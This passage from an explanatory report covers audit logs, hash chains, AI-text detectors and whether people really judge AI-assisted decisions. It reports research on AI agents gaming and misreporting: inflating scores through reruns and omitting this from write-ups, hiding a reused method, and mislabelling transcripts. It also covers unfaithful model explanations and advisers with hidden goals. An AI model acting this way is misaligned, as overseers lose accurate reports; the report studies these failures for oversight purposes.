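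*BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI-designed genomes, acknowledges this weakness in its own log. Whoever controls both the log and the checking software can rewrite the chain, or cut off its end, since the remaining entries still form a valid chain. An institution should therefore regularly send the latest hash and the number of entries to someone outside its control. Some designs publish the hash on a blockchain, a ledger that many parties hold. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that this can reveal later changes without revealing the document, whereas readers of a log that an organisation runs for itself must still trust that organisation. Filing the hashes with an independent auditor would give much the same protection.

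### Finding one entry among a million

To check a hash chain from the start, an auditor has to work through every entry. With a Merkle tree, the auditor can check one entry without going through the others. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) uses these trees for public logs of the certificates that prove a website's identity. The software hashes every entry, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating the pairing and hashing until a single "root" hash remains.

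In their example with seven entries, the log's operator can prove that the fourth entry is in the log by giving an auditor three hashes: one for the third entry, one for the first two together and one for the last three together. The auditor hashes the fourth entry and combines the result with each of these in turn. If the final result matches the root, the entry is in the log.

Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. Since 2<sup>20</sup> is 1,048,576, a proof for a log of a million entries needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. An auditor could confirm that Okafor's correction was in the log without seeing the other 999,999 entries. A similarly short proof shows that the log is "append-only", meaning that today's log still begins with all of yesterday's entries.

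A dishonest log operator could still show one root to the auditor and another to a court. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't prevent this, but the auditor and the court could detect it by comparing roots.

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues) extends the idea to signed statements about any product. An outside service checks that a statement meets its rules, adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt. The statement can be encrypted, so a company could register the Heron approval without publishing it. If the company later produced a different approval, the receipt would show that it had changed. The service doesn't check whether the approval was sensible, and it can't log a statement that nobody sends.

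### Signatures and timestamps

The signer's software makes a digital signature by combining the entry's hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key signed this exact text. The signature is valid even if Holt lets a colleague use the key or signs an argument copied from a chatbot.

A trusted timestamp comes from an outside authority. According to the manual for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption toolkit, the user's software sends the authority only the file's hash. The authority adds the date and time, signs the result and sends it back. In the standard for this method, Adams (2001) describes the timestamp as evidence that the data existed before a particular time.

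A timestamp shows that an entry existed by a certain time, but not how long before then it was written. If Ruiz invents a reason on Friday for a decision she made on Monday, she still gets a valid Friday timestamp. A reader can spot the four-day delay only if the decision has its own timestamp. This is another reason to make each entry when the event happens, as compliance guidance cited in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) recommends.

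### A signed log with an email missing

All these tools protect whatever someone entered, whether true or false, and they can't reveal an event that nobody entered. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with an invented firm that says a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes every check. It lists three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail server delivered four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account.

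Zhao proves that the problem is general. An agent that sent only approved emails can have the same log as one that also sent an unapproved email and left it out. Anyone who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases, so they can never safely confirm the firm's claim that every email was approved. One proven unapproved email is enough to refute the claim, but confirming it takes independent evidence that covers every email. If that evidence is missing, the auditor should call the claim undecidable and name the missing record.

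The claim that the team used no other AI tool is harder to confirm than the claim about emails. The firm can send all its email through one server, but it has no comparable way to record every chatbot an employee might open on any device.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the problem on real coding agents. A program called a harness runs such an agent, passes messages between the model and its tools, and usually writes the only record of what happened. The researchers made one harness write false records in 28 runs, leaving out a reply from the model in half of them and adding a sentence the model never produced in the other half. The harness's own hash chain passed all 28 records as intact.

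Records can also lose material without any intent to deceive. In 19 of 28 runs, an unmodified harness called SWE-agent rejected some of the model's replies and saved neither the replies nor the rejections, yet the records looked complete.

Careful reading did not reliably show whether a record had been altered. Researchers altered 115 records in one place each and mixed them with the originals. One AI examiner flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

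A second record, made by the researchers' software outside the harness, worked much better. The software logged every message to and from the model, every process that started and every file that changed. In a test with rules fixed in advance, comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes and had no human collaborator, so the test doesn't show how well this would work for a month-long evaluation. None of the 16 agent frameworks the researchers examined kept a record that an outsider could check independently.

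### How people game a record

Someone can make a record look better than the work by logging only the run that gave the preferred answer. They can also develop an idea with a chatbot on their own phone and then type it into the official system, which will log it as a person's proposal. Or they can wait until the outcome is known and write a reason that fits. In each case, every entry may be authentic, and a hash chain will detect no alteration.

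Many gaps in a record have innocent causes. In *Inspectable AI for Science*, Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues (2026) note that researchers often use AI in an exploratory way and across several tools, which makes it hard to link that use into one record. An auditor who finds a gap should therefore ask about it before assuming dishonesty, although people who fear losing trust or being sued do have reasons to leave things out.

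### Do outside logs and controlled workplaces help?

One remedy is to compare the institution's log with the AI provider's, since an evaluator who deleted an awkward exchange from the institution's log couldn't delete it from the provider's. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and all of them exactly matched the log kept outside the provider.

An auditor can check a record against the AI provider's copies only if the provider keeps them and the auditor knows which accounts to ask about. This check also fails when an AI company uses its own model to test its own model, because the provider is then the company being examined. Such a company would need to send copies to an outside auditor as the work happens.

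A controlled workplace blocks more ways to bypass the record. In the test with fixed rules, the agents could reach the internet only through the logging software, and no other connection succeeded. The equivalent for people is a managed computer in a room without phones. This is reasonable for an afternoon of scoring Heron's transcripts, but not for a month of thinking about threats. Even in such a room, an evaluator could arrive with an idea a chatbot gave them the night before.

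Writing-process recorders save keystrokes, pauses and pasted text. They can show that a report grew over several hours instead of appearing all at once, which helps an author who faces a false accusation. But *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* (2026) points out that evidence of a person typing a text doesn't show that they composed it.

Spot checks are cheaper. If an institution picks 5% of reports at random and interviews each author about how they reached their conclusions, someone who hides AI use in 20 reports has a 64% chance of at least one interview (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>). If an interview exposes hidden use half the time, the chance of discovery is about 40%. For a single report it is 2.5%, so spot checks are better at discouraging habitual hiding than at catching isolated cases. Interviews can miss hidden use because they test what the author understands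 now, and someone who has studied a chatbot's argument may explain it very well.

### What content credentials add

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains a standard for attaching a signed history to a file. These "content credentials" can show which tool made the file and when, what edits followed, and whether AI made any of those edits. The signed history includes a hash of the content, so later changes to either the history or the content can be detected. The standard grew out of concern about faked media, but C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) confirms that it also covers PDF and common Office files.

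A checking tool labels a credential "valid" if nobody has tampered with it or the file, and "trusted" if the signer is also on C2PA's list. C2PA stresses that neither label means the content is true. Credentials are optional, and re-exporting a file or taking a screenshot can remove them. By May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's conformance tests.

For a safety report, credentials would be most useful on finished files, such as charts or a signed PDF. They attach to the file, not the ideas in it, so when an evaluator copies a paragraph from a chatbot into a new document, the credential isn't copied with it. A reader can therefore learn almost nothing from a missing credential about whether AI helped.

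### How accurate are AI-text detectors?

If the record may be incomplete, an institution might try to detect AI use from the text itself. AI detectors got a bad reputation in 2023. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes a study by Weixin Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. The paper notes that this result may not apply to current detectors.

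Recent detectors are far better at separating purely human text from purely AI text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero on 200 texts of each kind, and both classified every text correctly. With samples this small, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 1.5%.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Frontier models need only one text*. Pangram flagged none of 9,687 English texts by people, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model given a simple instruction, flagged one. Each caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but the test used public datasets.

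Mixed authorship is much harder to classify. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested Pangram and GPTZero on abstracts of academic papers. Neither flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After a model had rewritten the abstracts to improve their style, the detectors flagged between 38% and 80%, depending on the detector and the period. The rewriting went further than correcting grammar, but the research was still entirely the original authors' own. When the researchers ran AI-written versions through software that disguises AI text, the detectors caught at most about 4%. Anyone relying on a detector alone would therefore accuse many people who had openly used AI to polish their prose and miss most of those who had hidden AI's part.

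The detectors also disagree with each other. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero classified 108 of 500 articles as human that Pangram had classified as AI. The number of false alarms also depends on how an institution treats uncertain results. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero's false alarms rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" and low-confidence results as AI use. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 academic documents before and after professional human editing, and some of its 13 detectors gave higher AI scores after editing while others gave lower ones.

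Some newer tools also judge who had the ideas. Desai and colleagues' test included stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 attributed the ideas to AI in 98% of these stories, compared with 68% for IdeaLens, a detector built for this task, and 30% for Gemini 4 Argon. The best results suggest that software could sometimes detect the kind of influence people most often forget. But a story contains many choices of plot and character, and a single objection in a safety report would probably give a model much less evidence.

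### Why half the accused may be innocent

Even an accurate detector can be unfair if the offence is rare. Suppose AI wrote 10 of 1,000 reports, in breach of the rules, and a detector catches 90% of AI-written reports but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 9 of the 10 and about 10 of the other 990, so slightly more than half of the accused authors are innocent.

The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate and on what else people use AI for. The last row below assumes that 300 of the other authors had a model polish their text, which the rules allow, and that the detector flags 38% of them, the lowest rate Karr and colleagues found.

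| Situation | Guilty authors flagged | Innocent authors flagged | Innocent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% false alarms | 9 | 10 | 52% |
| 0.01% false alarms | 9 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 1% false alarms, and 300 authors used permitted polishing | 9 | 121 | 93% |

The low false-alarm rates in the newest tests would nearly solve the original problem, but they were measured on text that AI had neither written nor edited. As permitted AI editing becomes normal, the last row is more realistic. Karr and colleagues advise institutions to consider a score only alongside drafts, revision history, disclosed AI use and the author's explanation. A flag can justify opening the log or arranging an interview, but it shouldn't decide the outcome of either.

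### The cost of fuller logging

Logging more makes some kinds of omission harder, but it also exposes private information about staff and the people they write about. An evaluator's chats may contain a patient's details, a half-formed doubt about a manager or a question she was embarrassed to ask a colleague. If she knows her employer reads them all, she may avoid the managed account, which would make the log less complete. An official might do the same if the public could request his chats.

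Removing names may not protect her. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous, never-published reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, and it correctly named the reviewer 55% of the time. Models did poorly with people they had little information about, so the risk is greatest for experts who have published a lot. If Okafor is one of them, a reader with access to such a model might identify him from the wording of his objection.

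Some designs limit how much private material the log exposes. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) encrypts every entry and lets the operator reveal a single event to an auditor, although it explicitly doesn't try to show that every event reached the log. *aiAuthZ* (2026) erases the content of old entries but keeps their hashes, so an auditor can still check the chain but can no longer read those entries. Very short entries need extra protection, because anyone could hash likely words such as "approved" and see which one matches.

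Access can also vary by reader. Binkyte and colleagues suggest that a reviewer might see a summary and the hashes, while a trusted auditor sees redacted logs. Zhao adds that the second, independent record should hold only what is needed to test the claim. To check whether a person approved each email, for instance, an auditor needs the recipient, the time and a hash of the attachment, but not the message.

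For a decision like Heron's, full logs of the managed AI accounts are probably worth keeping, with copies outside the company, because they cover the exchanges most likely to matter. Recording every keystroke is harder to justify because it is far more intrusive and still can't show whether the person typing got the idea from a chatbot at home.

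## Does a signed explanation show that a person made the judgement?

A complete, unaltered log of the Heron evaluation would contain the assistant's reasons for its marks, Holt's reasons for approving the release, and Holt's signature. All three could be authentic even if something the assistant never mentioned had influenced its marks, and even if Holt had taken his reasons from the assistant. Researchers test explanations by secretly controlling what influences a choice, then checking whether the explanation mentions it. Models and people both often fail this test.

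### What a model's explanation leaves out

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor might hope to use that text as a record of how the model reached its conclusion. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so a faithful explanation would mention the hint.

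Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Explanations that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a more detailed explanation isn't necessarily more faithful.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. They acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. On average, they acknowledged only 53.9% of hints that appealed to their tendency to agree with people, and 35.5% of hints that appealed to their tendency to stay consistent. An evaluator who tells an assistant what she already thinks may therefore influence its answer without finding any trace of this in its reasoning.

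A model's visible answer can omit even more than its reasoning does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) used the same data to compare the two in 10,506 cases where the model had chosen the wrong answer that the hint suggested. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the visible answer didn't. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the highest score in Young's test, did this in 92.5% of its cases. If the provider releases the reasoning, an institution should therefore store it with the answer.

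These tests may make written reasoning look less useful than it is. A model can copy a hinted answer without working anything out, whereas a long calculation forces it to write down more of what the answer depends on. But the researchers knew which influences to look for, an advantage that auditors lack in ordinary work.

The way a question is framed is one such influence. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) gave agents identical numbers with different descriptions of what they represented, in medicine, elections and geopolitical forecasting. The description changed how some agents analysed the data. According to the paper, institutions rarely record the beliefs that guide an agent's choices.

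The opposite problem is information that a model has read but not used. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026), a study of AI financial analysts, points out that a model may correctly retrieve a fact from a company's filing without the fact affecting its recommendation. Asking the assistant whether it noticed a warning in Heron's transcripts would not show whether the warning had influenced its advice.

### Agents that oversold their research

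Agents can also leave out things they have clearly recognised. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing time to invent a better way to train a model. Epoch compared their methods with one from a recent paper that neither model had seen. The better attempt achieved 15% of that method's improvement, after an adjustment for speed.

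Both agents reran nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score. For example, if a useless method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above its true level on average.

The transcripts show that both agents recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns at all. Owen and Bye aren't sure whether this was deliberate cheating or confusion. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, had probably seen the paper in training. It got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method, which it never mentioned.

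Epoch's staff could correct the results because they had the transcripts and the time to read them. A manager with only the write-ups would have had detailed, mostly true descriptions of methods that did very little. An institution also should not let the agent label its own transcripts, because Anthropic has reported simulations in which agents mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later.

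### People misreport their reasons too

Asking a person for the reason has the same weakness. *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when the researchers asked.

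In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most 26% of the swaps. When they didn't notice, they usually explained a choice they hadn't made, and some cited features that only the rejected face had.

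Neither experiment shows that people are always wrong about their reasons. Choosing stockings or faces takes little thought, and someone who has worked through a calculation can usually retrace it. But experts don't always explain their judgements better than novices do. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which estate agents valued houses after seeing manipulated asking prices. These prices influenced the agents as much as they influenced students. The students admitted this, while the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement.

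An explanation is still useful, because a reader can test the argument wherever it came from. If Holt writes that vetting keeps beginners away from Heron, a critic can check whether it does. But the critic can't conclude from his explanation that this argument persuaded him, or that he thought of it.

### Fifty analysts and a hidden coin toss

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) points out that institutions often assume an expert who uses an AI agent still makes the important decisions. Herdagdelen and colleagues tested that assumption with 50 practitioners of causal inference, which uses data to estimate the effect of something. The participants spent about an hour working with Claude Code on invented data from a farming cooperative. They had to estimate whether a subsidised advice service had made the cooperative's farms more productive, then recommend expanding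 or ending the service. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), the cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3 to 4%.

The analysis involved five decisions with two defensible options each, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

| Decision | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield for each unit of operating cost | Yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust their output for other differences | Compare how their output changed over time |
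| Which farms to assess | All members | Only those enrolled in the service |
| How to weight them | By production | Equally |
| What to recommend | End the service | Expand it |

For each participant and decision, a coin toss set which option the agent would favour. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) explains that the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, never falsify data and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The study therefore compared two versions of the same agent that argued for opposite options.

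On the first four decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Chance alone would produce 50%, so the 86% needs some adjustment:

effect of the agent's preference = 86% − 14% = 72 percentage points

On average, 86% of participants chose an option when the agent favoured it, and 14% chose it when the agent favoured the alternative. If nobody deliberately did the opposite of what the agent suggested, its preference determined about 72% of the choices. Participants would have made the other 28% the same way whatever the agent favoured, and half of those matched its preference by chance.

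The direct effect on the final recommendation was much smaller, at 17 points, and could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.069). But the agent's preferences on the first four decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The researchers hadn't planned that analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence. The result is still plausible, because the choice of measure and method can determine whether the service appears to work.

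KIberblick reports that in 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Ye's "judgment ownership checkpoints", which require a person to explain and defend a judgement, might not have caught this, because many participants could explain their choices with the agent's arguments.

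The experiment has several limits. The researchers told the agent to take sides, used one task with synthetic data, and recruited people who knew the methods but not farming. They also registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. Nearly a third of the participants had at most two years' experience in analysis, but IT之家 reports that neither experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence.

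Agents may have consistent preferences even when nobody assigns them any. In a separate check, an agent that wasn't told to take sides chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If ten teams used that agent, they might all reach the same recommendation and mistake their agreement for ten independent opinions.

### Is it a mistake to follow the agent?

Both options in this experiment were defensible, so following the agent wasn't an error. The participants may have found its arguments convincing, much as a judge can properly adopt a lawyer's argument. But a judge normally hears the other side as well, and this agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the alternative.

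The agent also seems to have improved the work. IT之家 reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 to 65 minutes. Banning the agent to protect analysts' independence could therefore make the analyses worse. An institution should keep the agent but stop counting the analyst's signature as a second opinion.

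Deference is more dangerous when one option is worse. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about everyday decisions. Some advisers had a hidden goal of promoting an inferior option, such as a product that locks the buyer into a subscription. These advisers shifted preferences towards the inferior options by up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios. In those scenarios, 87% and 79% of participants called the two advisers with hidden goals helpful, compared with 98% for a neutral adviser. The participants were ordinary consumers, so experts might have resisted better.

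Evidence on automation bias among professionals is mixed. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) studied 20 professionals who thought aloud while completing a data-science hiring assessment with the same AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. People with more expertise more often slowed down to divide up the task and check the agent's output. Participants chose how much to delegate, so the heavier delegators may have produced more invalid solutions because they were weaker analysts.

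The Transmitter describes a study in which fifty professionals read breast X-rays with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers were significantly worse at finding difficult cancers when they used the software. Six people is a small group, but the result is a reason to test even the best reviewers.

### Refusing a claim in 1.2 seconds

Sometimes a reviewer barely looks at the case. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported on a system the US health insurer Cigna used to check claims. Software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for it. It sent the mismatches to company doctors, who could refuse them in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

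Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the software was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that nobody went without care because the reviews took place after treatment. A patient could still receive an unexpected bill. Many of the refusals may have been correct under Cigna's rules, but if a doctor never opened the file, her signature shows only that she accepted the software's result.

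In such a case the signature can mislead a patient, who may decide not to appeal after reading that a doctor reviewed her claim. "Software applied our list and a doctor approved the batch" would be a more accurate record.

### Who absorbs the blame?

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person closest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failures, which protects the technology and the company behind it. In one of her examples, the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that the automation had also left them poorly prepared to take over.

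A person can also sign off on a decision without having judged it. Suppose a company expects an engineer to approve 400 AI-written code changes a day. If she works eight hours without a break, she has 72 seconds for each. If one change disables a safety monitor, the provenance record will correctly name her as the approver, even though she had no realistic chance to examine the change. The person who set the quota may not appear in the record.

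A good reply to Elish's concern is that a named person has a reason to check. Without a name, everyone involved can assume that somebody else checked. *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) provides indirect support. In five experiments, 3,132 people faced difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Those with access to the advice almost stopped saying "I don't know", and were right about a third as often as those without it. When the researchers rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, participants followed the AI less and answered more accurately, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI.

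Incentives help, but they don't remove the influence, and they can't give the engineer more than 72 seconds. Naming her is fair only if she has the time and information to examine a change and the authority to reject it. An institution could record these conditions beside the signature, along with the name of whoever set the workload. If she approved a change after an hour's review with the full file open, she would find it much harder to claim that she had no control.

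The problem is also older than AI. Pistillo and colleagues cite 1997 work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole on the gap between formal and real authority. When subordinates prepare the options, the person with the power to decide tends to approve what they propose. AI makes this more common because it can prepare far more proposals than a manager could read.

### What review times and override rates can show

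The easiest check is to measure how long each review takes. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a 1,200-word case file takes five minutes to read, so a reviewer who approves it in ten seconds hasn't read it. But a long review is weak evidence of independent judgement. Participants in the farming experiment worked for about an hour and still followed the agent in most decisions. Software may also mismeasure review time by counting a lunch break as reading or missing time spent with a printed copy. Kingsland's short chat sessions were inconclusive for the same reason.

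An override rate, the share of AI recommendations that a person changes, is hard to interpret without knowing how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a benefits tool makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases. One official finds and corrects all 50. Another changes 50 cases at random, which on average would correct two or three mistakes and create about 47 new ones. Both have an override rate of 5%. A manager who required a rate of at least 5% could easily get the second official's results.

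Override rates are more useful for comparisons. If officials with similar cases change 6% of recommendations in the morning and 1% in the late afternoon, fatigue is a likely explanation. A fall to zero after the ministry doubles the workload would also be worth investigating. In both cases, the manager would still have to read some of the files.

### What changes when people answer first

Recording the person's view before showing them the AI's gives stronger evidence that the person made the judgement. In 77% of decisions in the farming experiment, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. Many participants probably had no opinion at that point, so the agent's view became their starting point. KIberblick compares this with anchoring, the well-documented effect in which the first number someone hears pulls their later estimates towards it.

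Participants who had already taken a side still switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them. They switched 53 percentage points less often when it agreed, so the agent probably caused most of these changes. A recorded first view is therefore better at revealing influence than at preventing it. If a reviewer's notes show that she changed her mind in 60% of disagreements, her manager can ask what persuaded her each time.

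Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could ask for the user's opinion before giving their own, or make the best case for every option. Both are easy to try, but the experiment didn't test either. Turner advises analysts to be able to explain, before signing, why each choice fits the question and how the conclusion might change under the alternatives. The second explanation is harder to fake, because the analyst has to run the alternatives. In the farming case, she would have to report whether the service still looked worthwhile when measured by yield per hectare.

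### Planting errors on purpose

A seeded-flaw test measures directly whether reviewers catch mistakes. Pistillo and colleagues point to two precedents in the United States. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray screens and measures how often the screeners notice them. Clinical laboratories must analyse samples whose correct results the tester knows but the laboratory doesn't, and face sanctions if they don't take part.

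Both systems have lessons for AI review. The airport images appear during ordinary work, so screeners can't save their attention for an announced test. Laboratories usually know which samples are tests, but US rules require them to handle those samples like any patient's and forbid sending them to another laboratory. A similar rule for AI reviewers would forbid passing a suspected test to a second model that they don't normally use. Such programmes also take sustained effort. In 2016, the US Government Accountability Office called on the airport agency to ensure its test data were complete and fully used.

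For Heron, the company could secretly reverse the assistant's marks on 10 transcripts and mix them with the others before Okafor's review. Someone else would keep a sealed list of the changes and restore the marks before anyone calculated the score. Suppose Okafor catches 8 of the 10. His observed detection rate is 80%, but a sample this small leaves a lot of uncertainty. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that are compatible with the result:

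[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of planted flaws, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 10, the formula gives (0.992 ± 0.314) / 1.384, or 49% to 94%. This range is too wide to tell whether Okafor is an excellent reviewer or misses about half of the errors.

| Flaws caught | Observed rate | Compatible true rates |
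|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 67% to 89% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |

A reviewer who catches only 60% of flaws in the long run has about a one in six chance of catching at least 8 of 10. An institution could combine results from many reviews to get a useful estimate for a whole team, but this would hide differences between team members.

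The test must also count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every planted flaw. Some of the unaltered cases therefore need checking too. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Reversed marks may be easy to spot, but it is much harder to notice that a marking scheme omits a valid method of attack, as Heron's did.

Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flawed AI proposals among the decisions that a company reserves for people, and reporting how many the reviewers override. They acknowledge that such tests probably overstate how often reviewers catch real flaws, because reviewers behave differently if they suspect a test. There is no published test of the people who back up the companies' AI monitors, which is a serious gap because so few transcripts reach a person.

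Seeded flaws can't measure deference on questions with two defensible answers, because neither answer is a flaw. For those, an institution could adapt the coin toss from the farming experiment. It would take old cases, give half of its reviewers an AI draft that argues for approval and the other half one that argues for refusal, and compare their decisions. If 80% approve after reading the first draft and 30% after reading the second, the choice of draft changed the approval rate by 50 percentage points. No applicant is harmed, because the cases are old, but reviewers may take them less seriously than live ones. The institution should tell its staff beforehand that it runs such tests, even though some will then read every draft more carefully than usual.
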